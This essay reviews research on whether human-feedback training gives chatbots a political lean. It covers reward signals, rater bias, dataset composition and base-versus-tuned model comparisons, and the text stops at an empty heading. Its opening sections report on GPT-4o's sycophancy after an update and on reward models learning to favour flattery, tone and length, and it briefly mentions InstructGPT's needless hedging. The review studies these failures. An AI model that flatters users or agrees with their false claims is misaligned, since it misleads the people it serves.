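OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

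A small shift in reward weights can be enough to make a model more flattering. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.76. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.76, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its reward weights.

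The ratings here came from users themselves, so no rater had to guess what the user wanted. Even so, giving more weight to users' approval seems to have made the model worse for them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can like a flattering answer when they read it and still be badly served by an assistant that always flatters.

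OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. The company had no test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". When a company both trains and tests a model on approval, the tests are unlikely to show that approval has become a bad guide.

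The episode is strong evidence that approval can mislead, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up ratings in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that tested each change separately. OpenAI's account also counts somewhat against the deflationary view, since another reward signal had been preventing the problem, though it is unclear how much of that signal came from raters.

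### Features that nobody meant to reward

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, presented at the AAAI conference on AI, tried to separate what a reward model should learn from what it picks up by accident. They used 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons and two versions of an open reward model, from before and after it was trained on those comparisons. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. They called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features and the other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler" features. They then estimated how many points each feature added to the score, holding the others constant.

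Training on Anthropic's comparisons raised the reward model's value for harmlessness from −0.85 points to 2.09 and lowered its value for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore already rewarded eloquence before this training, and it still did afterward. On this evidence, human feedback mostly trained the reward model to favor what its developers wanted.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model still scored the answer that the human had rejected higher. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human and the later one did not. These disagreements may not all be the reward model's mistakes. Where both versions disagreed with the human, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. It also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. Many of the human choices may therefore have been close to arbitrary, although the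 two language models could also have missed the same differences.

The researchers tested the effect of style directly by having another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the humans fell from 74% to 71%. If the preferred text became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. This effect is small, but a change in tone alone should not have affected the reward model's choice.

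The researchers chose which features to count as accidental. Their "spoiler" features included breaches of privacy and sexually explicit content, and a developer would probably be glad that the reward model had learned to penalise those.

### Length, confidence and hedging

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so raters have good reason to prefer them. A reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then get a higher score by padding its answers. Lambert and Calandra list a bias towards long responses among the known problems of RLHF and cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which investigates length in RLHF. Language models used as judges can have the same bias, which is why AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

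Confidence can mislead raters when they can't check the facts, as it sometimes did the crowd workers in the test with misconceptions.

InstructGPT had the opposite fault, needless hedging, which OpenAI suspected came partly from telling raters to reward humility. A rater might still prefer its hedged answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, because GPT-3 answered the same question with confident nonsense, saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

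Hedging was also useful in some cases. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to be truthful but uninformative, while GPT-3 was worse at avoiding confident falsehoods. Rewarding caution can thus produce both a sensible refusal to guess and an evasive answer about a pumpkin.

Approval therefore has no fixed direction. It can favour boldness when raters can't check an answer, and caution when their instructions praise humility.

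### Ordinary requests and political ones

Most of the evidence for rival views is also consistent with the deflationary view. Raters who want two paragraphs approve of getting them, so a model trained on their approval learns to follow instructions. On most requests, the deflationary and instruction-following views predict the same behaviour. They differ when a worse answer is more pleasing, such as one that agrees with a user's false claim.

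On a political question, raters could approve of answers that agree with the user. Tests from 2022 had already shown models trained with RLHF repeating a user's stated politics. On contested moral claims, the preferred answer was also more agreeable on average in all three sets of comparisons. These claims were not specifically political, but they are closer to politics than questions about rice production or poetry.

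Raters who follow instructions not to take sides might also approve of answers that sound balanced. Lambert writes that the industry has moved towards models that are balanced across views of controversial issues. On the deflationary view, this means only that developers now reward balance, not that the models have become neutral in any deep sense.

If approval can produce a model that agrees with everyone, a model that leans left and a model that presents both sides, we can't use this view to predict which one to expect unless we specify whose approval counts. If users' approval is the cause, for instance, answers should change with the politics that a user reveals. A lean that stays the same for every user would need another explanation, such as the raters' own tastes or the pretraining text.

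### Whether better feedback closes the gap

Defenders of human feedback reply that these faults come from careless feedback. Clearer instructions, more knowledgeable raters and written criteria should bring what raters approve of closer to what users need.

There is decent evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic without retraining it, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it scored. Community Alignment showed a much smaller preference for agreement than the other two sets, which suggests that the way developers collect comparisons matters, though its prompts and answers also differed. By 2025 OpenAI was rewarding correctness, safety and compliance with its Model Spec as well as answers that users liked. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour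 block a release.

The case for expert raters relies more on inference. Experts would presumably have done better than the crowd workers on the hardest misconceptions, but the study did not test any experts. OpenAI's expert testers did notice something wrong with GPT-4o, though the company overruled them.

Written criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and, separately, on rules that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for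 those trained on the opposite rules.

The difference is only 3 percentage points, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the difference varied. Still, the difference went in the same direction for all 20 of the selected values, and it grew during training.

The same study suggests that developers have considerable control over the result. It gave 14 commercial and open models prompts designed to invite sycophancy, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Companies also differ in their training methods, data and base models, so better feedback alone can't explain the low rates. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the prompt, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and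 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Lambert thinks over-optimisation can never disappear entirely while the reward comes from a learned model. Developers can reduce it more easily where a claim has a known answer, because they can check whether the raters or the written rules favoured a falsehood. Many political disagreements have no known answer. On these, a rule to respect the user's opinions could teach a model to be fair or merely to agree, and raters might rate both kinds of answer equally highly.

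## How much of the feedback concerns politics

Political disagreements with no known answer are hard for raters to judge well, but they may make up only a small part of what raters see. Their share is hard to estimate because few developers publish their data and the researchers who have studied the public datasets do not all count the same thing. The available counts are low, usually a few per cent.

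### What InstructGPT's customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues had raters sort the customer prompts in the reward model's data by type of task. The table's last column adds an invented political request of each type.

| Type of task | Share of prompts | A political request of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% | Write a speech for a candidate |
| Open questions | 12.4% | What does the Senate do? |
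| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Think of five campaign slogans |
| Chat | 8.4% | Argue with me about the election |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make this letter to my senator more polite |
| Summarising | 4.2% | Summarise this manifesto |
| Classification | 3.5% | Sort these posts by party |
| Other | 3.5% | |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | What would this bill change? |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | List the politicians in this article |

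The feedback was probably about everyday tasks. The sample prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble real ones include requests for a story about a bear at the beach and for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. People often cite the category figures as evidence too, but the categories describe the form of a request and not its subject, so a political request could fall into any of them.

Raters marked 6.9% of training prompts as sensitive, which is the closest figure to a count by subject. Heated political prompts were presumably only part of that share, and it would not include calm questions about politics, such as how a bill becomes law.

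Raters also labelled the answers. They gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. Four of these asked whether the answer missed the task, kept to the user's constraints, made up facts or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The other seven asked whether it:

- contained sexual content
- contained violent content
- encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them
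- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion
- expressed a moral judgement

None of the labels is specifically about politics, although a partisan answer should have counted as expressing an opinion. All seven labeled features were too rare in answers to customers' prompts for the researchers to find significant differences between models.

That result shows that opinions and moral judgements were uncommon, but not that training left them unchanged. Suppose that training halved the share of answers expressing an opinion, from 1% to 0.5%, and that raters labelled 1,000 answers from each model. They would expect to find 10 such answers from one model and 5 from the other. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

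√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1000 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 1000) = 0.39 percentage points

The difference of 0.5 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually require about 2 to call a result significant. With these invented numbers, a test would probably not detect even a halving.

### Counts in open datasets

Anthropic's published comparisons are the best-studied human feedback from a commercial developer. In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues hand-labelled 6,501 items from them by the main human value each expressed. Information for immediate practical use accounted for 37% and knowledge for its own sake for 31%. The category covering justice and the rights of humans and animals was the smallest of seven, at 3.1%.

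The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three complete datasets. It classified 1.76% of Anthropic's data as justice and rights, compared with 0.17% of a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4 and 0.04% of WebGPT, OpenAI's dataset of comparisons between long answers to questions. People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels agreed with 84% of them.

The justice and rights category covers more than politics. In one item, a user saw no reason not to hit his dog, and in another, a user asked how to buy a slave. A question about which branch of the military is largest was counted as knowledge, and a question about tax policy might have been too. Requests for racial slurs were counted under civility and tolerance, which made up 7.6% of the hand-labelled items. The study therefore doesn't give the share of conversations that were political, but it shows that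 most of them were about getting information.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, came closer to counting politics itself. They used two language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their main subject was OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published the data from each stage of training. About 2.6% of the documents for supervised fine-tuning leaned one way or the other, as did 2.3% of those for DPO. The average over four pretraining collections was 5.4%, so post-training contained less than half as much political material, in proportion, as pretraining did. (The political part of the post-training data was also more one-sided.)

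These figures could be too low, because "neutral" covered balanced or centrist writing about politics as well as nonpolitical text such as recipes. A separate check found that the neutral documents were mostly not about politics. In a test on news, the classifier also missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones. However, the researchers excluded collections of code and mathematics from their samples, along with the data for OLMo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, which consists mainly of those two subjects. Including this data would lower the political share of training as a whole.

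### What people choose to talk about

The political share of feedback also depends on what developers ask raters to do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and score the answers. They asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree on.

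The instructions had a large effect on what people discussed. People who could talk about anything tended to choose popular culture, cooking and travel. Those asked to discuss something controversial were more likely to bring up abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Those asked to discuss something personally important more often chose relationships, religion and job searches. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the type of conversation.

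Topics also varied with participants' backgrounds. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people were more likely than younger ones to discuss elections. A developer could therefore get a very different share of political feedback from the same number of raters by changing the instructions or the country the raters come from.

The subject of a conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. A company that collected only everyday conversations could therefore choose a model that people like less on controversial subjects, and its data would not show this.

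In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% and the other two at about 24% each. Tutoring accounted for roughly 10% of all messages.

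Politics is not one of these three topics, but it can fall under any of them. A question about current events counts as seeking information, and a letter to a senator counts as writing. The figures also measure use rather than training, although the two overlap when a company trains on its users' prompts or ratings, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Based on these figures, politics is unlikely to dominate what users ask for, but they don't show what share of requests is political.

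### What separates the preferred answer from the other

Counting comparisons by subject can also mislead, because in preference training the model learns from the difference between two answers. Suppose a user asks about rent control, both answers support it, and the rater picks the clearer one. That comparison is about politics, but it mostly teaches the model to write clearly. If one answer supports rent control and the other opposes it, the rater's choice may teach the model a position.

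The audit by Obi and colleagues could not separate these cases. Their classifier gave justice and rights the same 1.76% share among Anthropic's preferred answers as among the rejected ones. Each preferred answer is paired with a rejected answer from the same conversation, so the shares would be similar if the labels mostly recorded the conversation's subject.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, given how its answers differ, from the preferences its raters express. If the paired answers never differ in their politics, the raters' choices can't reveal their political preferences.

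Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text down into a limited number of recurring features, so they did not have to decide in advance what to look for. In seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of the preferences. The features that raters rewarded varied a good deal between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while Anthropic's and PRISM's raters disliked them. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

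PRISM's participants also gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Kirk and colleagues found that refusals, such phrases, length and formatting together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Still, a dislike of refusals and disclaimers could matter a lot when a user asks a chatbot for its view on abortion. It would favour a model that answers over one that declines, even if no rater cared which side the answer took.

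### From a small share to a large effect

Critics who call RLHF political could accept all of these counts and reply that a small amount of political data can have a large effect. Solaiman and Dennison provided early evidence for this in 2021 when they trained language models on a small dataset chosen to express particular values. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the models then kept to those values better when answering questions. Obi and colleagues add that the method reduced toxicity without making the models perform worse. Like RightWingGPT, these models were trained on selected examples rather than raters' comparisons, so the result is better evidence about small datasets in general than about RLHF.

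Only 2.3% of OLMo 3's DPO data leaned left or right, but that is still about 5,100 documents, roughly nine times as many as the original examples Rozado used to train RightWingGPT. However, Rozado's examples all pushed the model in the same direction, while the OLMo 3 documents leaned both ways and were mixed with more than 200,000 others.

The mathematics of RLHF gives a further reason not to treat share as a measure of effect. Reinforcement learning maximises an average over prompts, which we can write as

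total = Σ p(x) · J(x)

where p(x) is the share of training prompts that are x, and J(x) is the expected reward on that prompt minus the KL penalty. If the model can choose its answers to each prompt independently, it maximises the total by maximising every J(x) separately. The best answers to x then do not depend on p(x), as long as it is above zero. This is why the ideal solution contains the reward, β and the starting model, but not the prompt's frequency.

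In that ideal case, the share of prompts that are political doesn't matter. A low β, for instance, would enlarge a majority among raters by the same amount whether one prompt in ten was political or one in ten thousand.

In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and every prompt changes the same parameters, so frequent subjects usually have more influence than rare ones. The reward model also needs enough comparisons on a subject to learn what raters prefer. If few comparisons concern politics, its scores for political answers depend largely on what it learned from other subjects.

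This is how comparisons with no political content could have political side effects. Suppose that raters of recipes, emails and travel plans like careful qualifications, and that the reward model learns to add 0.5 points for them. The starting model gives two answers about rent control equally often, a carefully qualified one in favour and a blunt one against. If the reward model has no other reason to prefer either, and β is 0.2, the tuned model's odds of giving the qualified answer are

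exp(0.5 / 0.2) = 12.2 to 1

The model would therefore support rent control about 92% of the time, although no rater judged an answer about housing. If the starting model's answer in favour had been blunt and its answer against had been qualified, the same training would have made it more likely to oppose rent control.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that style and position go together in the starting model's answers. Researchers could test whether they do in practice, and often enough to matter, by removing every political comparison from an open dataset, training a model on the rest, and checking whether its answers to political questions still changed. InstructGPT became better at following instructions involving computer code and foreign languages, which makes some effect of this kind plausible, but following instructions is a much more general behavior than taking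 a side.

Obi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model can hardly learn the full range of cases from so few examples about justice and rights, and they worry about its use in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. Both concerns could be right, since a few thousand examples may be enough to give a model a general tendency, such as declining to take sides, but too few to teach it to tell a contested question from one where one side has the facts wrong.

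The number of people affected also matters. If only 1% of ChatGPT's more than 2.5 billion daily messages were political, that would still be more than 25 million a day. Ceron and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their vote, and that using it improved political knowledge about as much as searching the web did.

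### What companies do not disclose

The share of feedback that concerns politics has been measured only in open datasets, and the commercial models that most people use learned from other data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had released about six families of models. The companies' stated goals were consistently helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and they mentioned politics only briefly. OpenAI mentioned safety training for political persuasion tasks in connection with GPT-4.5, and Google wanted Gemini 1.5 to prefer neutral answers, "including political neutrality".

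Chalkidis's survey relied mainly on technical reports and system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. It is evidence that developers have not presented politics as a main purpose of their feedback. Chalkidis's broader conclusion, that developers do not seem to address political bias, is too strong as a description of the companies today, since both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution have rules on political even-handedness.

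The survey also shows that the companies disclose little about the data. Chalkidis graded each release from 0 to 4 on ten questions, such as how the developers chose their annotators and prompts. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given detailed information, and only for early models. Early projects collected roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons, while some later ones used millions. Of the six families, only Anthropic's Claude had any published preference data, and that came from the 2022 project. Prompt selection, which largely determines how much of the feedback is political, was among the least documented steps.

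Outsiders don't know what share of the feedback for current commercial models is political, how often the two answers in a political comparison take different sides, or what instructions the judges had. Models may now do much of the judging. Meta and Alibaba acknowledge that models generated most of their more recent training data, and Chalkidis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their latest documents how they use human data, if they still use it.

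Even a published count would not show how heavily developers weight each part of the data. If 1% of the comparisons are political and a developer uses each of them five times and the rest once, they make up 5 / (99 + 5), or 4.8%, of what the model trains on. Tests of the finished model can't recover the share or the weighting, because a few heavily weighted comparisons and many lightly weighted ones could produce the same behaviour.

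Companies have legitimate reasons, including their users' privacy, not to release the conversations themselves. But they could still publish the number of comparisons on each subject and the weight given to them. OpenAI published a table of this kind for types of task in 2022.

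## Whether the political lean comes from feedback or from pretraining

Tests of a finished chatbot can't show which stage of training gave it a political lean. Most studies find that tuned models lean somewhat left of centre, and people who call RLHF political often blame the raters. But a tuned model has learned from a large part of the web, example answers and raters' preferences, and any of these could have caused the lean.

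### Five explanations

The most familiar explanation for the political lean is that raters reward opinions they share. If so, the lean should first appear when a model trains on their preferences, and hiring raters with different political views should change it. Raters would also have to see pairs of answers that take different sides.

The lean might instead come from the rules that developers write for the people or models that rate answers. If so, companies with different rules should produce models with different leans, even if they pretrain on similar text. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100, the most conservative, to +100, the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, though its scores varied so widely that this could be chance. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*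 (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found that Grok models were the most conservative on average, but every model it tested came out on the Democratic side when answering a survey of American voters. A developer can probably make its model differ from the rest, but these scores don't show whether xAI did so through rules, example answers or its choice of text.

The political lean may also come from the pretraining text. If that text contains more arguments for one side, a base model should lean that way before any post-training, and most strongly on the issues where the text is most one-sided. This would also explain why models from rival companies lean alike, since they are trained on much of the same web text.

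Training a model to be truthful could also give it a political lean. Raters reward accurate answers, and on some issues one party's usual position may fit the accepted facts better than the other's. A model that learned to prefer true statements about chemistry and geography might also prefer that party's position on climate change. If this explanation is right, the lean should be large on issues that depend heavily on facts, and small or absent on questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just.

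In the Astral Codex Ten post *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, Scott Alexander suggests that when raters reward a model for being nice and helpful, it learns to answer every question as a nice and helpful person would, including questions no rater asked. If its pretraining text associates kindness with left-wing views, the model will express those views too. Training for helpfulness alone should then change a model's politics, along with other traits it associates with kind people. On this account, both stages contribute to the lean, because raters reward kindness and the model learns from the pretraining text what kind people believe.

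### Models before and after post-training

Alexander was commenting on *Discovering Language Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022. They had a language model write large sets of test statements, such as ones a political liberal would agree with, and asked people to check a sample. They then tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, on these statements after different amounts of RLHF.

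According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, more RLHF made the models agree more often with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones, so the net shift was to the left. Model size had no strong effect, though larger models changed faster in training. The models also moved towards Eastern religions over Abrahamic ones, and towards virtue ethics over utilitarianism. Presumably no one had told the raters to reward Buddhism, so Alexander looked for an indirect cause.

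The raters in this experiment rewarded only helpfulness, so the leftward shift appeared without any harmlessness training. That matters for Levin's theory that training against hateful text pushed ChatGPT to the left. The rise in agreement with both sides is harder to interpret. It may come from a general tendency to say yes, and an expert Alexander consulted suspected sycophancy. In a separate test, the models tended to agree with whatever politics an invented user's biography suggested, but this effect grew with model size, and RLHF barely changed it.

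Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of the American public. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, summarise the result by saying that base models start further right and move left after fine-tuning. OpenAI's DaVinci003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, which is more unanimous than any large group of voters. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty could explain this figure, because it can turn a modest majority into near-certainty, but Santurkar and colleagues did not test this.

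In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre and the base models did not. He called the base-model result inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions coherently. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he again found base models close to the centre on three popular questionnaires, but the report's three other methods showed a very mild left lean that the questionnaires may have missed.

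Faulborn, Sen and colleagues reached a similar result in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025). The base models they tested scored around zero overall, and the tuned versions were further left in all three families of open models. The size of the tuned models made little difference.

Aldahoul and colleagues made the most careful of these comparisons. They gave the base and tuned versions of three models 46 policy questions from a large 2022 survey of American voters, then repeated the test with the survey's 2024 questions. On the scale for the 2022 questions, people who call themselves strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

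| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All three tuned models ended up near the average strong Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it, and that pretraining data is not the main cause. This conclusion fits Qwen and Falcon better than Llama. On the 2022 questions, the Llama base model scored −1.73 and its tuned version scored about −2.7, so nearly two-thirds of the tuned model's lean was present before post-training.

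### Why a base model can look centrist

A model that answers at random will usually score near the centre of a political test. If a base model has a lean but often answers incoherently, the test will understate the lean. Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions coherently, gives left-leaning answers to a share s of those, and guesses on the rest. Then

measured share of left-leaning answers = c · s + (1 − c) · 50%

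Suppose s is 80% both before and after post-training. If the base model answers only 30% of the questions coherently, the test records 59% left-leaning answers. If the tuned model answers 95% coherently, the test records 78.5%. The measured lean more than triples, from 9 points above an even split to 28.5, although the underlying preference hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects every comparison of this kind.

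Aldahoul and colleagues ran each model five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" listed first. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other base models' most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so random answers can't explain the whole shift.

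Changing the order would not expose a model that tends to say "support" whatever the proposal, and such a model would look centrist on a survey with similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. The base models did give a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. After tuning, their answers were about as consistent as those of strong partisans. Post-training could have given them a new lean or let them express an existing one more reliably.

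These researchers compared models that companies had already released. A tuned model has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing it with its base model can't separate their effects. Aldahoul and colleagues say their result is consistent with earlier evidence that RLHF changes political positions. But Meta used no reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1, as Tam notes in another before-and-after comparison, and the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning might have produced the shift on their own.

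### The balance of the training text

Ceron and colleagues measured how much training data was political and how much of that leaned left or right. They studied three open models whose pretraining collections don't overlap. In every collection, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29.

| Data | Model | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
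| Main pretraining | OLMo 3 | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining | OLMo 3 | 1.7 |
| Pretraining | Falcon 2 | 2.3 |
| Pretraining | Pythia | 2.6 |
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 3 | 6.3 |
| Comparisons for DPO | OLMo 3 | 4.5 |

The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. Ceron and colleagues also looked at which news outlets the articles came from, without using the classifier, and found the same imbalance in the three pretraining collections they could check.

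They next tested whether models take the positions that are common in their data. They used 239 statements from guides that help European voters choose a party, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, so they put each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the results into eight issues, such as migration, the environment and social welfare. For the data, they counted the documents that supported or opposed a policy and calculated

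stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. Over the eight issues, the correlation between the data's stances and the models' stances averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, it was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining data, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO. The base model's answers already leaned the same way as those of the later versions, but they were weaker and less consistent. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant. It gave many invalid answers and slightly favoured restricting migration.

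This is the best evidence that the lean begins in pretraining, but eight issues are few. To find the 95% confidence interval for a correlation r over n issues, one converts it to

z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converts the results back. For Falcon 2, where r is 0.88 and n is 8, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The true link could be nearly perfect or only moderate.

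The correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's positions are. If post-training doubled every stance score, r would stay the same. A base model with mild views and a tuned model with firm ones can therefore correlate equally well with the data. The high correlation in the OLMo 3 base model is consistent with the finding that tuned models are further left.

Nor can the correlations show which data a model learned from, because the collections resemble each other so closely. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with one collection, and that collection correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other collection must be at least

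0.88 × 0.96 − √( (1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.96²) ) = 0.71

It would be this high even if the model had never been trained on the other collection. For the same reason, we can't attribute the position of OLMo 3's tuned version to its fine-tuning examples. On five of the eight issues, those examples leaned the same way as the pretraining text, only more strongly.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower subject. It compares models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents from their training data. Ceron and colleagues describe the link it found as strong. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' opinions and the post-training data, even though all the models had been through post-training. This supports the pretraining explanation, unless the post-training data contained too little about the cases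 to show a link.

### Truthfulness and the reward model

Fulay and colleagues tested reward models for political lean. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was larger in larger models, though the three also differed in their data and training methods.

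Because preference data rewards many things, Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and used four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They removed the political content they found, which made up less than about 2% of any dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

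They also considered whether style could be the cause. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negatives. A simple model that uses only short runs of words showed the same lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the lean there. The model showed no clear pattern like this on the other three datasets.

If the lean arose because left-leaning statements are more often true, it should be greatest on the topics where facts matter most. Adding each topic's estimate to the overall effect gives the gaps below, where a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The columns have different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

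| Topic | Reward models trained on preferences | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The models trained on truthfulness favoured the left on labour unions by a gap more than three times as large as on climate change, and they favoured the right on the death penalty. This pattern counts against the idea that the models prefer the left because its claims are truer. Facts about chemistry and geography don't settle whether unions are good for workers. The models may have learned in pretraining to associate certain kinds of statement with each other, but Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

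A reward model can inherit such associations because developers normally build it from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that they persist. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". Another, built by the same developer on Meta's Llama with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The researchers found the same contrast in the base models.

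Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models with identical data and settings but different starting models, and measured their preferences for words about personal achievement and words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed early in training and levelled off after about a third of it, without closing. More data helped, and something like 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Preferences for achievement or relationship words are not the same as right and left, so the experiment shows that a reward model can retain values from pretraining, but it does not show that a political lean persists in the same way.

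If a political lean persists in this way, pretraining could cause a shift that appears only during reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model scores left-leaning answers on housing 0.2 points higher because of its pretraining, and no rater has judged an answer about housing. With β at 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a left-leaning answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4. A language model that starts with even odds would then give the left-leaning answer 88% of the time. Tests before and after this stage would show a sharp move to the left that the raters did not cause, so the timing of a shift is weak evidence about its origin.

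### Fine-tuning on other subjects

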